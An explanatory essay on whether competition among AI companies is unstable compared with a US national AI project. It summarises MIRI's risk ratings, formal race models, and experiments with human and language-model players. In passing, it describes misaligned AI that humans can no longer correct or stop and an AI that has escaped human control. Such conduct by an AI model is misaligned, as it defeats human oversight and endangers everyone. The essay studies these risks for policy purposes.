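# Is a corporate AI race unstable? Its risks compared with those of a US national project

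## The two arrangements and what "unstable" means

The corporate AI race is the competition among private companies to build the most capable artificial intelligence. The leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are mostly American, and the US government has so far left most decisions about the technology to them. Critics call this arrangement unstable. Some of them want Washington to take over the work and run it as a national project. Others think such a project would be at least as dangerous and want governments to stop the race altogether. Defenders of the current arrangement reply that competition brings the benefits of AI sooner and prevents power from being concentrated in one place.

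Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Training such a system produces a huge set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, including a thief who copies them. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses humans at every strategically important task in science, business and war. Nobody has built it, but several companies are working towards it. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. In a weak system this is a defect to repair, but in a strong enough one it could lead to loss of control, where humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests.

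### Who decides, who pays and who can stop

The best-known comparison of the two arrangements is *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. The paper describes several courses that AI development might take and how each could go wrong. Barnett and Scher reject both corporate competition and a national project, but their descriptions are a useful starting point even for readers who disagree.

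Under the light-touch arrangement, companies decide how to build and release advanced AI, and the government intervenes little. A chief executive or board makes the final decision. The government may still require protection against theft, buy AI for military use, or regulate to ease competition somewhat. Barnett and Scher compare the companies to defence contractors, which largely run themselves while selling to the state and following its security rules.

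Investors and customers fund the corporate race. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to more than $2 trillion and included a warning to investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

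Any company can stop its own work but not its rivals'. Stopping everyone requires a common rule that limits development by all competitors at once, and a government that regulates lightly has not imposed one.

This arrangement's advantages are mostly near-term. Barnett and Scher say it brings fast economic benefits, provokes other countries less, and is easy because it is what happens by default. It is much less clear where it should lead in the long run. They sketch some possible endings: an American lead so large that companies and government can dictate terms to other countries, defensive technology good enough to make other people's AI harmless, or an international agreement that each side can verify. All of these depend on alignment, the task of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend, being fairly easy, which Barnett and Scher doubt.

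In a national project, the US government directs the building of advanced AI and aims to stay ahead of all other countries. It might nationalise existing developers, set up its own laboratory, partner with industry or back one company. Some versions involve centralisation, which means merging several developers into one project, while others keep several teams under one authority. In each case, government officials take over the decisions that chief executives and boards make now.

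The public would presumably pay much of the cost. Barnett and Scher's precedents are the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, each of which took about half a percent of US economic output in its peak years. The same share of a roughly $30 trillion economy would be around $150 billion a year, or five times the funding round that OpenAI was seeking.

The national project has a more definite purpose than the light-touch arrangement. It would keep powerful AI from adversaries, chiefly China but also smaller hostile states and terrorist groups, while advancing American systems as fast as possible. It would probably use AI to do AI research, with each generation speeding up work on the next, until it built superintelligence. The United States could then use the superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage and shut down competing projects abroad. A decisive strategic advantage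 is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. Barnett and Scher take this plan from essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner and by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

A government that had absorbed every domestic developer could also halt all of them with one decision, which Barnett and Scher count as an advantage of the project. But a project whose purpose is to win would be under military pressure to continue, and they point out that the people running it might have to give up power to stop. The government would therefore have more formal power to stop development than under the light-touch arrangement, but it might not be more willing to use it.

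The two arrangements differ in who directs development, but there is a good deal of middle ground between them. Either could include export controls on chips and federal help with security at AI companies, and Barnett and Scher expect government involvement to grow gradually.

By that test, the United States in late 2026 has a light-touch arrangement with some federal oversight. The companies own their models, raise their own money and choose what to train. An executive order of 2 June 2026 expressly disclaims any authority to create licences or permits for AI models (Alston & Bird, *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*). It also calls for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to certain frontier models for 30 days before deployment (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration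 with AI Developers*). In October a White House task force declared it mandatory for AI companies to report and remedy security incidents, but its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Basu describes the accord that leading companies signed with the White House in September as "deliberately light-touch". The arrangement is least light-touch when models are released. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring government approval before a model's release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. That would give officials a real say over what reaches the public, though not over what companies build. The bill is one of three that would let the government block dangerous models, and Congress has passed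 none of them.

### How Barnett and Scher rate the risks

Barnett and Scher describe two other scenarios besides these arrangements. In Off Switch and Halt, countries jointly build the means to monitor and shut down dangerous AI development, and at some point use them. In Threat of Sabotage, great powers limit AI progress by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

They compare all four by the risk of catastrophe from loss of control, misuse, war and lock-in. Loss of control here means that humanity as a whole loses its influence over the future, probably by going extinct, not just that a company loses control of one system. Misuse means that malicious or careless people cause catastrophic harm with AI, for example by making biological weapons. War means a conflict over AI between great powers. Lock-in means that harmful values or rulers become permanent, as under a worldwide authoritarian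 regime that nobody can remove.

| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-touch arrangement | High | High | Middling | Middling |
| National project | High | Low | High | High |

Loss of control is rated high in both rows because, in Barnett and Scher's view, both arrangements rush towards superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. Misuse is rated higher for the corporate race because companies can publish powerful models or have them stolen, whereas a government project would guard its weights and apply safeguards centrally. War and lock-in are rated higher for the national project because an openly declared American bid for supremacy would alarm China more than business as usual does, and it would concentrate control of the technology in one government.

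These ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements, which they say follow mainly from the general descriptions of the scenarios. They did not measure anything or attach probabilities. Both arrangements are rated "high" on loss of control, the risk that matters most to them, but with only three grades, the two risks could still differ greatly. The grades also do not rank the arrangements overall. The national project is two grades better on misuse and one grade worse on both war and lock-in, so a reader's preference will depend on how bad each outcome would be.

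Some of the differences are also less certain than the grades suggest. Barnett and Scher call the net effect of a light-touch arrangement on the distribution of power "unclear" in the body of their text, because several competing companies could still produce extreme inequality or a seizure of power. MIRI's *Summary*, a later account for general readers, says only that the light-touch arrangement "may" carry a "slightly lower" risk of war and of authoritarian lock-in than a national project.

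Barnett and Scher's conclusions also depend heavily on assumptions, and they list the main ones: alignment is a hard technical problem, AI will go from roughly human level to far beyond it in less than a decade, and defences will often fail against AI-assisted attacks. If alignment is hard, it makes little difference who wins a race to superintelligence, because the winner loses control too. Someone who expects alignment to be easy should lower both "high" ratings for loss of control, and will then care a great deal about who controls the technology.

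They prefer the international halt. They rate it low on every risk except lock-in, which they rate as middling, and they accept that it would be hard to bring about and might have to last for decades. They wrote for MIRI's Technical Governance Team, not for MIRI as a whole, but MIRI itself draws the same conclusion.

### Three meanings of "unstable"

Barnett and Scher call the light-touch arrangement both "untenable" and "extremely unsafe". These are different criticisms, and people who call the corporate race unstable may mean either one, or something else.

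One meaning of "unstable" is that the arrangement will be replaced by another. This replacement claim is a prediction about politics. Barnett and Scher find it hard to imagine that governments will leave AI systems to private boards once those systems can help design new weapons or shift the balance of power between countries. Replacement might be an orderly change of law rather than a disaster.

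The undercutting claim is that one company's caution achieves little if its rivals rush. A developer that spends an extra six months on testing loses customers and investors to rivals that do not, and the world gets the hasty product anyway. The companies themselves recognise this pressure. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI reports early signs that AI is speeding up AI development and expects this to increase competitive pressure among developers and among nations.

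The catastrophe claim is that the arrangement ends in one of the disasters described above. Whether it is true depends heavily on technical facts, such as how hard alignment is, that political and economic analysis cannot settle.

A small example with invented figures shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. Two companies each choose between careful and hasty development. If both are careful, each earns 10 a year. If only one hurries, it earns 15 and the careful one earns 2. If both hurry, each earns 6. These figures already include whatever the companies themselves stand to lose in a disaster. Each company earns more by hurrying whatever its rival does (15 instead of 10, or 6 instead of 2), so both hurry, and both end up with 6 when they could have had 10. Economists call this an equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by changing its own behaviour alone. The undercutting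 claim is therefore true here, but the race is stable in the economist's sense.

Now suppose that each year of haste carries a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe that would mostly harm people outside the companies. For a long time, the same companies may compete under the same rules, with no visible sign of trouble and no government stepping in. But the chance that a catastrophe has happened reaches 18 percent after ten years and passes 50 percent in the thirty-fifth. The replacement claim is false in this world, and the catastrophe claim becomes more likely to be true than false if the race lasts long enough, because the risk accumulates each year.

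Changing the example gives other combinations. If the yearly risk is zero, the companies still undercut each other, which lowers their profits and perhaps the quality of their products but causes no catastrophe. A company with no rival may still misjudge its own system and lose control of it. If the government merges the two companies in the third year, a national project replaces the corporate race, and no domestic rival can undo the project's caution. But if a foreign project is close behind, the same figures may apply with countries in place of companies.

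Barnett and Scher make all three claims about the light-touch arrangement but do not always distinguish them. In one passage they say it is untenable because governments will step in once AI affects national security. In another they say it is untenable because of the dangers of misuse, misalignment and an upset balance of power. Those dangers would change the arrangement only if someone with the power to act noticed them in time. Barnett and Scher address this with a separate assumption that the US government will eventually take the consequences of advanced AI seriously.

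The replacement claim and the catastrophe claim are also in tension. A light-touch arrangement that is replaced early has less time to produce a disaster of its own, since it would have to last until AI was powerful enough to cause one. Anyone who holds both claims therefore needs a view about whether governments will act before the companies build something that nobody can control.

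## Why competing companies would cut safety: the formal models

Researchers have been modelling the undercutting claim mathematically for more than a decade. The two-company example in the previous section assumed its payoffs. In a formal model, researchers start with assumptions about what each company wants, what it knows and where the danger comes from, and derive how much safety the companies will give up. The results can show which assumptions the claim depends on and what would lead a profit-seeking company to slow down, but they cannot prove that real companies behave the same way.

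### A race between skill and caution

A lot of later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Capability usually decides the race when μ is large, but a team can greatly improve its chances by taking fewer precautions when μ is small.

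The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, the winner's safety level, and causes a disaster in which every team loses everything with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

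Suppose first that all capabilities are public. Call the leading team's advantage over the second team Δ (delta), and let the leader choose safety s. The second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, because it has to make up the whole gap in capability. Winning that way is worth just under s − Δ to the second team, since that is the chance that its less careful AI works. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore stays behind as long as

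s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the winner's safety is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety doubles to 0.6 and the chance of disaster drops to 40 percent. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the same lead allows complete safety. The second team doesn't overtake the leader in any of these cases, but in the first two the leader gives up some safety because it could be overtaken.

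Contracts can change enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge that the winner will donate part of its profits to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and every company values those donations as highly as its own profits, losing is only half as bad as before. An enmity of 1 then works like an enmity of 0.5, which is the improvement from 70 to 40 percent in the example. The pledge would be hard to enforce. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with that much money might gain the power to disrupt any legal proceedings against it.

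More teams usually make this race more dangerous because they shrink the leader's advantage. When n teams draw their capabilities at random, the average gap between the best and the second best is μ/(n + 1). With μ = 1, the gap is a third for two teams and a sixth for five. At an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five therefore raises the average chance of disaster from 67 to 83 percent.

What the teams know about capabilities also matters. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2:

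| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about capabilities has to pick one safety level for all situations. A small cut in safety improves its odds of winning only a little, because the gap to its rivals could be any size. Once capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival knows it could easily lose and cuts safety deeply. A leader far ahead can be safer, but only up to complete safety, so the safety gained in these races does not make up for the safety lost in close ones.

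Both patterns have exceptions. If enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for every team's capability to be public than for each team to know only its own. Extra teams can also lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. Only teams that know they are weak take risks here, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

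Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge is the most useful way to reduce the number of teams. In their model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety, which is the simplest argument for centralisation. That result holds only because the team in the model knows exactly how its precautions affect the risk and loses everything in a disaster.

### A shared hazard and a commercial prize

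In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and then find out who won. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a race month by month through what Gan calls the takeoff period. This period begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. An index F measures capability and rises from 0 to 1 over this period. Each company divides its computing power among serving customers, making its AI more capable and making it safer.

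The danger at any moment is the hazard, written λ (lambda). It is the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the danger from having a system of capability F in use, which accumulates for as long as the system exists. In the second term, Ḟ is how fast capability is rising, and k(F) is the danger of each step to a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which grows with time and with safety research. Each extra unit of S cuts the hazard by almost two thirds, and a year of research at the baseline rate adds about one unit. Adding up the hazard over the whole takeoff gives a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

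Slowing down therefore exposes the companies to the systems they already have for more months, but it also lets them reach the more dangerous ones with more safety knowledge. If they learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add exposure, and Gan finds that even companies acting together would then have no reason to slow down.

Companies compete for a prize, which stands for commercial leadership. If company n finishes the takeoff in month T_n, its chance of winning is

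p_n = e^(−κT_n) / [e^(−κT_1) + … + e^(−κT_N)]

where N is the number of companies and κ (kappa) sets how much an early finish helps. If κ is zero, the prize is a lottery that ignores speed. In the baseline κ is 0.075, so a company that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals wins with probability 55 percent instead of one third. The winner gets the prize Π, and each company also keeps a business worth B. A catastrophe caused by any company destroys all of it.

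Two forces push a company to go faster than is best for the industry as a whole. The first is the hazard externality, the part of the danger that falls on others. When one of three companies speeds up, it puts all three businesses at risk but counts only the risk to its own. The second is the contest for the prize. A company that finishes earlier takes the prize from a rival, but the industry as a whole gains nothing, because some company wins the prize at any speed.

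Gan compares these forces by asking how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard H before it is worth accepting. Under a common rule that maximises the companies' joint payoff, the answer is r, the monthly discount rate, which is the cost of waiting a month for one's money. A racing company demands

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where π is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake. The discount rate is 0.25 percent and π is one half. The first part is then 0.75 percent, three times the cost of waiting, because each company counts only a third of the loss. The contest adds 7.5 percent. A racing company thus accepts a month's delay only if it removes about 8.3 percent, or 33 times as much hazard as the common rule requires.

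| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75.0% |
| Three companies, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 11.8% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The last row may be the most useful for policy. The full common rule nearly stops capability research for years, which would be politically very hard to sustain. A rule that delays completion by only a year still leaves nearly a 50% chance of catastrophe.

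In all four rows, companies spend 5 percent of their computing power on safety research. If a regulator makes every company spend 25 percent on safety but leaves them free to race, they put all their remaining computing power into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75.0 to 53.6 percent. If they also coordinate their speed, the probability is 4.1 percent. In this model, an agreement to audit safety without limiting speed, such as the White House accord of September 2026, would therefore not slow the race.

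If one company slows down alone, the risk falls much less than under a common rule. When one of the three drops to the rule's 0.06 percent, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That is about a quarter of the improvement from applying the same limit to all three. A voluntary pledge by all three would not hold either, because each would gain by speeding up again.

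Full openness, by contrast, works as well as a common rule. If every company immediately publishes all its capability findings, they all work from the same frontier, so nobody can get ahead and the contest disappears. The hazard externality disappears too. Each company's research brings everyone's arrival forward and raises everyone's hazard in the same proportion, so the company weighs the whole danger against the whole gain in time. Gan does not expect real releases to work this well, because companies publish late, keep some research private and cannot stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish. The hazard in the model also covers only misalignment, not the harm people might cause by using the published findings.

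The racing figures of 18 months and 75 percent are inputs to the model. Gan took them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with its judgement that outside risk assessments and a government cap on risk could lower the probability to about 40 percent. Gan then assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, and set κ to produce that split. The discount rate, the size of the prize, the growth of computing power and the division of the hazard between its two terms are also assumptions. The model's result is the comparison with a common rule, which would stretch the takeoff to 69 months if racing is this fast and this dangerous.

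The common rule helps less when the starting risk is lower. If the probability of catastrophe under racing is 25 percent, the rule reduces it to 3.8 percent, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest also accounts for less of the gap between racing and the common rule. Even in the baseline, its share depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap, but removing it second closes only 39 percent.

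The calibration fails when the full-speed takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes companies settle on the assumed 50 percent. The companies still race, however. If κ stays at 0.075 and the takeoff would last nine months, they put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research and finish in seven. Rushing through a short, dangerous period reduces their exposure more, so delay is worth less to them.

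The fit also fails when the starting probability of catastrophe is below about 11.8 percent, because impatience and the hazard externality alone then push companies past 50 percent. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are below that threshold, at 5 to 10 percent, although those answers do not assume an 18-month takeoff. The fit fails too when the danger of having systems in use makes up more than about 79 percent of the total hazard, or when a year's pause would leave the risk above about 49 percent.

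### When companies slow down without a rule

Gan's companies choose a speed and stick to it, so they cannot reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for speeding up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that can do both. Each can change its speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents things like the state of alignment research and the preparedness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.

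A disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits can happen only when the more advanced company is above the threshold. The hazard then rises or stays the same as the gap widens. Profits grow at rate α with a company's own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Racing means both companies always develop at full speed. Pacing means that, once level at the threshold, they advance along it together at speed g.

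Fudenberg and Koh sum up the danger of racing in a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth exactly what it is worth with the true, changing one. Their main result divides the possibilities into three ranges:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the companies cannot keep up permanent pacing.
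- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The reasoning is easiest to follow when the hazard is constant. A racing company advances 1 − g faster than a pacing one. If both race, each company gains from its own extra progress and loses from its rival's, so its profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is smaller than that, both companies prefer racing to pacing together. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival doesn't slow down in return. When the hazard exceeds this larger amount, the leader slows down even if its rival doesn't, to protect its own profits. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety improves faster, at g = 0.8, they fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so companies pace at lower hazards.

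In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. Both would do better if they both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of the paper's examples, a company with a small lead can race at once or wait at the safety threshold until its rival catches up. If the rival never stops racing, the leader earns 0.3448 per unit of initial profit by racing and 0.3396 by waiting, so it races. If the rival will pace once the two are level, waiting leads to permanent safety.

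In the previous section's two-company example, each company gained by hurrying whatever the other did. In these models, that happens when the danger to the companies is small compared with the profit from speed. When the danger is larger, restraint can be in a company's own interest if its rival is restrained too. Patient companies are more likely to hold back, because they give more weight to the high hazards that come later in a race. Faster safety progress also makes restraint more likely, but if safety is too far behind, the leader keeps racing rather than wait for it to catch up.

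The conditions are less reassuring for everyone else, because companies hold back only when their own profits are in enough danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that racing adds 10 percentage points to each company's annual profit growth and brings a constant 2 percent yearly chance of disaster. That hazard is well below the lower cutoff, so both companies race, even though most people would find such a risk intolerable. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would pace more readily if they took any of society's losses into account.

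Higher risk does not lead to restraint in every model. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the risk does not affect whether a player delays or deploys. The winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe destroys both players even if one of them waited, so waiting gives up the prize without removing the danger. Greater danger is a reason to slow down only if one player's restraint can change what the other does, and the two models differ on whether it can. Well-designed liability laws could still deter a company in the second model.

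### Hidden progress and safety warnings

A company can respond to a breach of pacing only after noticing it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay L between building a model internally and releasing it, during which the rival sees nothing. A company that stops pacing can race for that whole time and build a lead of L(1 − g), where g is the speed at which safety improves, as a fraction of full speed. If g is one half and the delay is a year, the lead equals six months of full-speed work. The rival may then start racing too, but too late to undo the lead.

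Companies cannot sustain pacing at any delay when the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, but they can sustain it at every delay when the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, they can sustain it only up to a maximum delay, provided the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, inside the companies to report on models before release. A secret government project would have the same problem with its foreign rivals.

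This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where more information usually made the race more dangerous. The results differ because companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can see whether a rival is keeping to the bargain and retaliate if it stops. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only change how much safety they give up.

Even then, more transparency does not always help. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models companies that can never restart once they stop, each fearing that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster, which is certain to happen. At middling levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria. Somewhat faster detection can then make things worse by tempting each company to wait until it sees the other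 stop, which can destroy the equilibrium in which both stop immediately. That equilibrium returns only when detection becomes faster still.

Safety warnings have a similar side effect. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies a laboratory that finds solid evidence of a dangerous capability and can warn the people who would have to defend against it. The warning also gives a competitor some evidence that the laboratory is ahead. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, and OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". According to Ding, public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

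In the model, the most advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they lose the most when a rival speeds up. Paying laboratories to report produces more warnings, but over a wide range it also makes a rival more likely to speed up after each warning. Voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident when the laboratory's only reward is preventing one. A laboratory that shares in the danger gives a warning only if the defensive benefit outweighs the extra risk from its rival. A large enough subsidy can lead it to report even when the extra risk is greater.

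### What the models leave out

The companies in Gan's model, like those in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, know how the danger depends on their choices and agree about it, but real executives may not. An executive who thinks the risk is close to zero will race with or without a rival, so putting that person in charge of a merged project would not help. The models also largely leave out customers. No company in them can win business by being safer, though a bank or hospital might well pay for safety.

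Gan's companies cannot choose how much to spend on safety, and the threshold in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* rises at the same speed whatever the companies do. Gan's common rule maximises the companies' joint payoff and ignores the benefits to customers and the harm to everyone else, so it is a standard for what is best for the industry, not for society. People may also not behave as the equations predict, which is why experiments with human players, such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), matter.

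### Does the number of competitors matter?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) mainly examines fragmentation, the division of an industry among more companies. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. In the model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, the industry devotes more of them to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

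When there are more than a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an account by the authors' policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they make it safer when the number of companies is below that threshold and more dangerous when it is above. Restricting computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry of two or three companies.

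Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues split a fixed pool of resources, whereas each new company in Gan's model brings its own computing power. In Gan's baseline, companies still race harder as their number grows. The baseline assumes that the industry's total hazard at any given speed doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each new company adds its own hazard instead, companies may spend a smaller share on research as their number grows, because each still takes into account at least as large a share of the danger it creates. Total risk still rises with the number of companies in every case Gan calculated, which ranged from one company to five.

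Competition can also make companies release AI too late. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two companies that choose when to release AI that may be unsafe. If the first to release gains a large advantage, both may release too early. But if a release reveals more about safety than private testing does, each may wait to learn from the other's release. For a given first-mover advantage, as the chance that the AI is unsafe rises, the companies go from releasing too early to waiting too long, and then to a range where neither would release early even if they coordinated. Choi and colleagues assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm. That assumption is much more realistic for a faulty medical tool than for an AI system that has escaped human control.

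The choice between companies and a national project depends most on how the risk changes as companies merge. In Gan's baseline, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent with three racing companies and 53 percent with two. With one, the racing formula reduces to r, the same standard as the common rule, so the probability would be about 6 percent. More than two thirds of the total reduction comes from the merger from two companies to one. A national project would get that benefit only if it absorbed every domestic company and had no serious rival abroad.

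Even a project with no rivals would take some risk. In *Racing to Ruin*, a monopolist keeps developing until the extra profit no longer justifies the extra danger, and competing companies never stop earlier. A government would weigh other things besides profit, but one determined to stay ahead militarily might accept more danger than a company would.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that a public project that put safety ahead of speed could offer a safer route to AGI. According to UChicago Harris, it could also encourage private competitors to be more cautious. It would do so by adding a competitor instead of merging the existing ones. The national project that Barnett and Scher describe, by contrast, would put speed first.

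## What experiments and company records show about safety investment

Experiments can test whether people in a simplified race behave as the formal models predict. Company records could show much more, but few are public.

### People in a two-company race

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a study in which pairs of people recruited online ran imaginary companies in a technology race. The analysis covered 338 players, about 44 percent of them South African and 11 percent Polish.

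In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 points instead of 1 if the rival played Safe and 2 points instead of 0.6 if the rival played Unsafe. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, and tied players shared it.

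Choosing Unsafe more often raised a player's risk of a setback, which wiped out all of their points. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a 60 percent cap, for example, a player who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20 percent risk. Only the winner, or players who tied for first place, could suffer a setback, so losers kept every point they had earned.

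These rules give the following expected earnings, in points, for a race of nine rounds:

| How the two play | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe (each player) | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe (each player) | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One Unsafe round against a rival who is always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

With a 90 percent cap, two players who always choose Unsafe lose almost everything. But a player who chooses Unsafe for a single round against a Safe rival still raises their expected earnings by more than two thirds, because a lead of half a step wins the whole prize.

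People played Unsafe almost equally often with a 90 percent cap and a 60 percent cap, although the researchers had predicted less Unsafe play with the 90 percent cap. Players' general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices either. Play was somewhat riskier in the 10 percent treatment, which the researchers added later, but after the first round that difference was too small to tell from chance.

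A rival's last move mattered more. When a player was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. People who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

The effect in the paper's title is less certain. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. That result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis ignores what players did in the first round. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, being behind was not associated with more risk-taking. The researchers looked for all these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, and they warn that the patterns are associations and don't prove that one move caused the next.

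The rules may also make falling behind look more dangerous than it is elsewhere. A player who expects to lose has no reason to play Safe, because Unsafe earns 1.4 extra points a round and only a player who catches up can suffer a setback. A company trailing in a race to dangerous AI would not be protected in this way, because a catastrophe would harm it as much as it harmed the leader.

Every player in the experiment had a rival, so it cannot measure how much risk the competition itself added, which is what matters most for a merger of companies into one project. The setback also harmed only the player who caused it, whereas much of the pressure in Gan's model comes from danger that a company imposes on others. The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that people often respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks too, even when they could lose a lot themselves.

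### Language models in the same game

Researchers sometimes use language models as stand-ins for human subjects. In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put several models through the same race and compared them with the people in the original experiment. The models differed enormously in how often they chose Unsafe in the first five rounds:

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
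|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was almost the same as the humans', but it played differently. A clustering program sorted most of the games into eleven common patterns. Human players used all eleven, while about half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of them. All of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two patterns, both of which began with mutual Safe play. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what humans and Claude Sonnet 5 did. The best predictor for GPT-5-nano was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the level of risk.

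It is doubtful whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this most thoroughly on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent of the time. The researchers also retold the game as different stories and replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. The share of Unsafe choices differed by up to 34 percentage points between these versions of the same game, but the differences disappeared when the researchers swapped the two letters.

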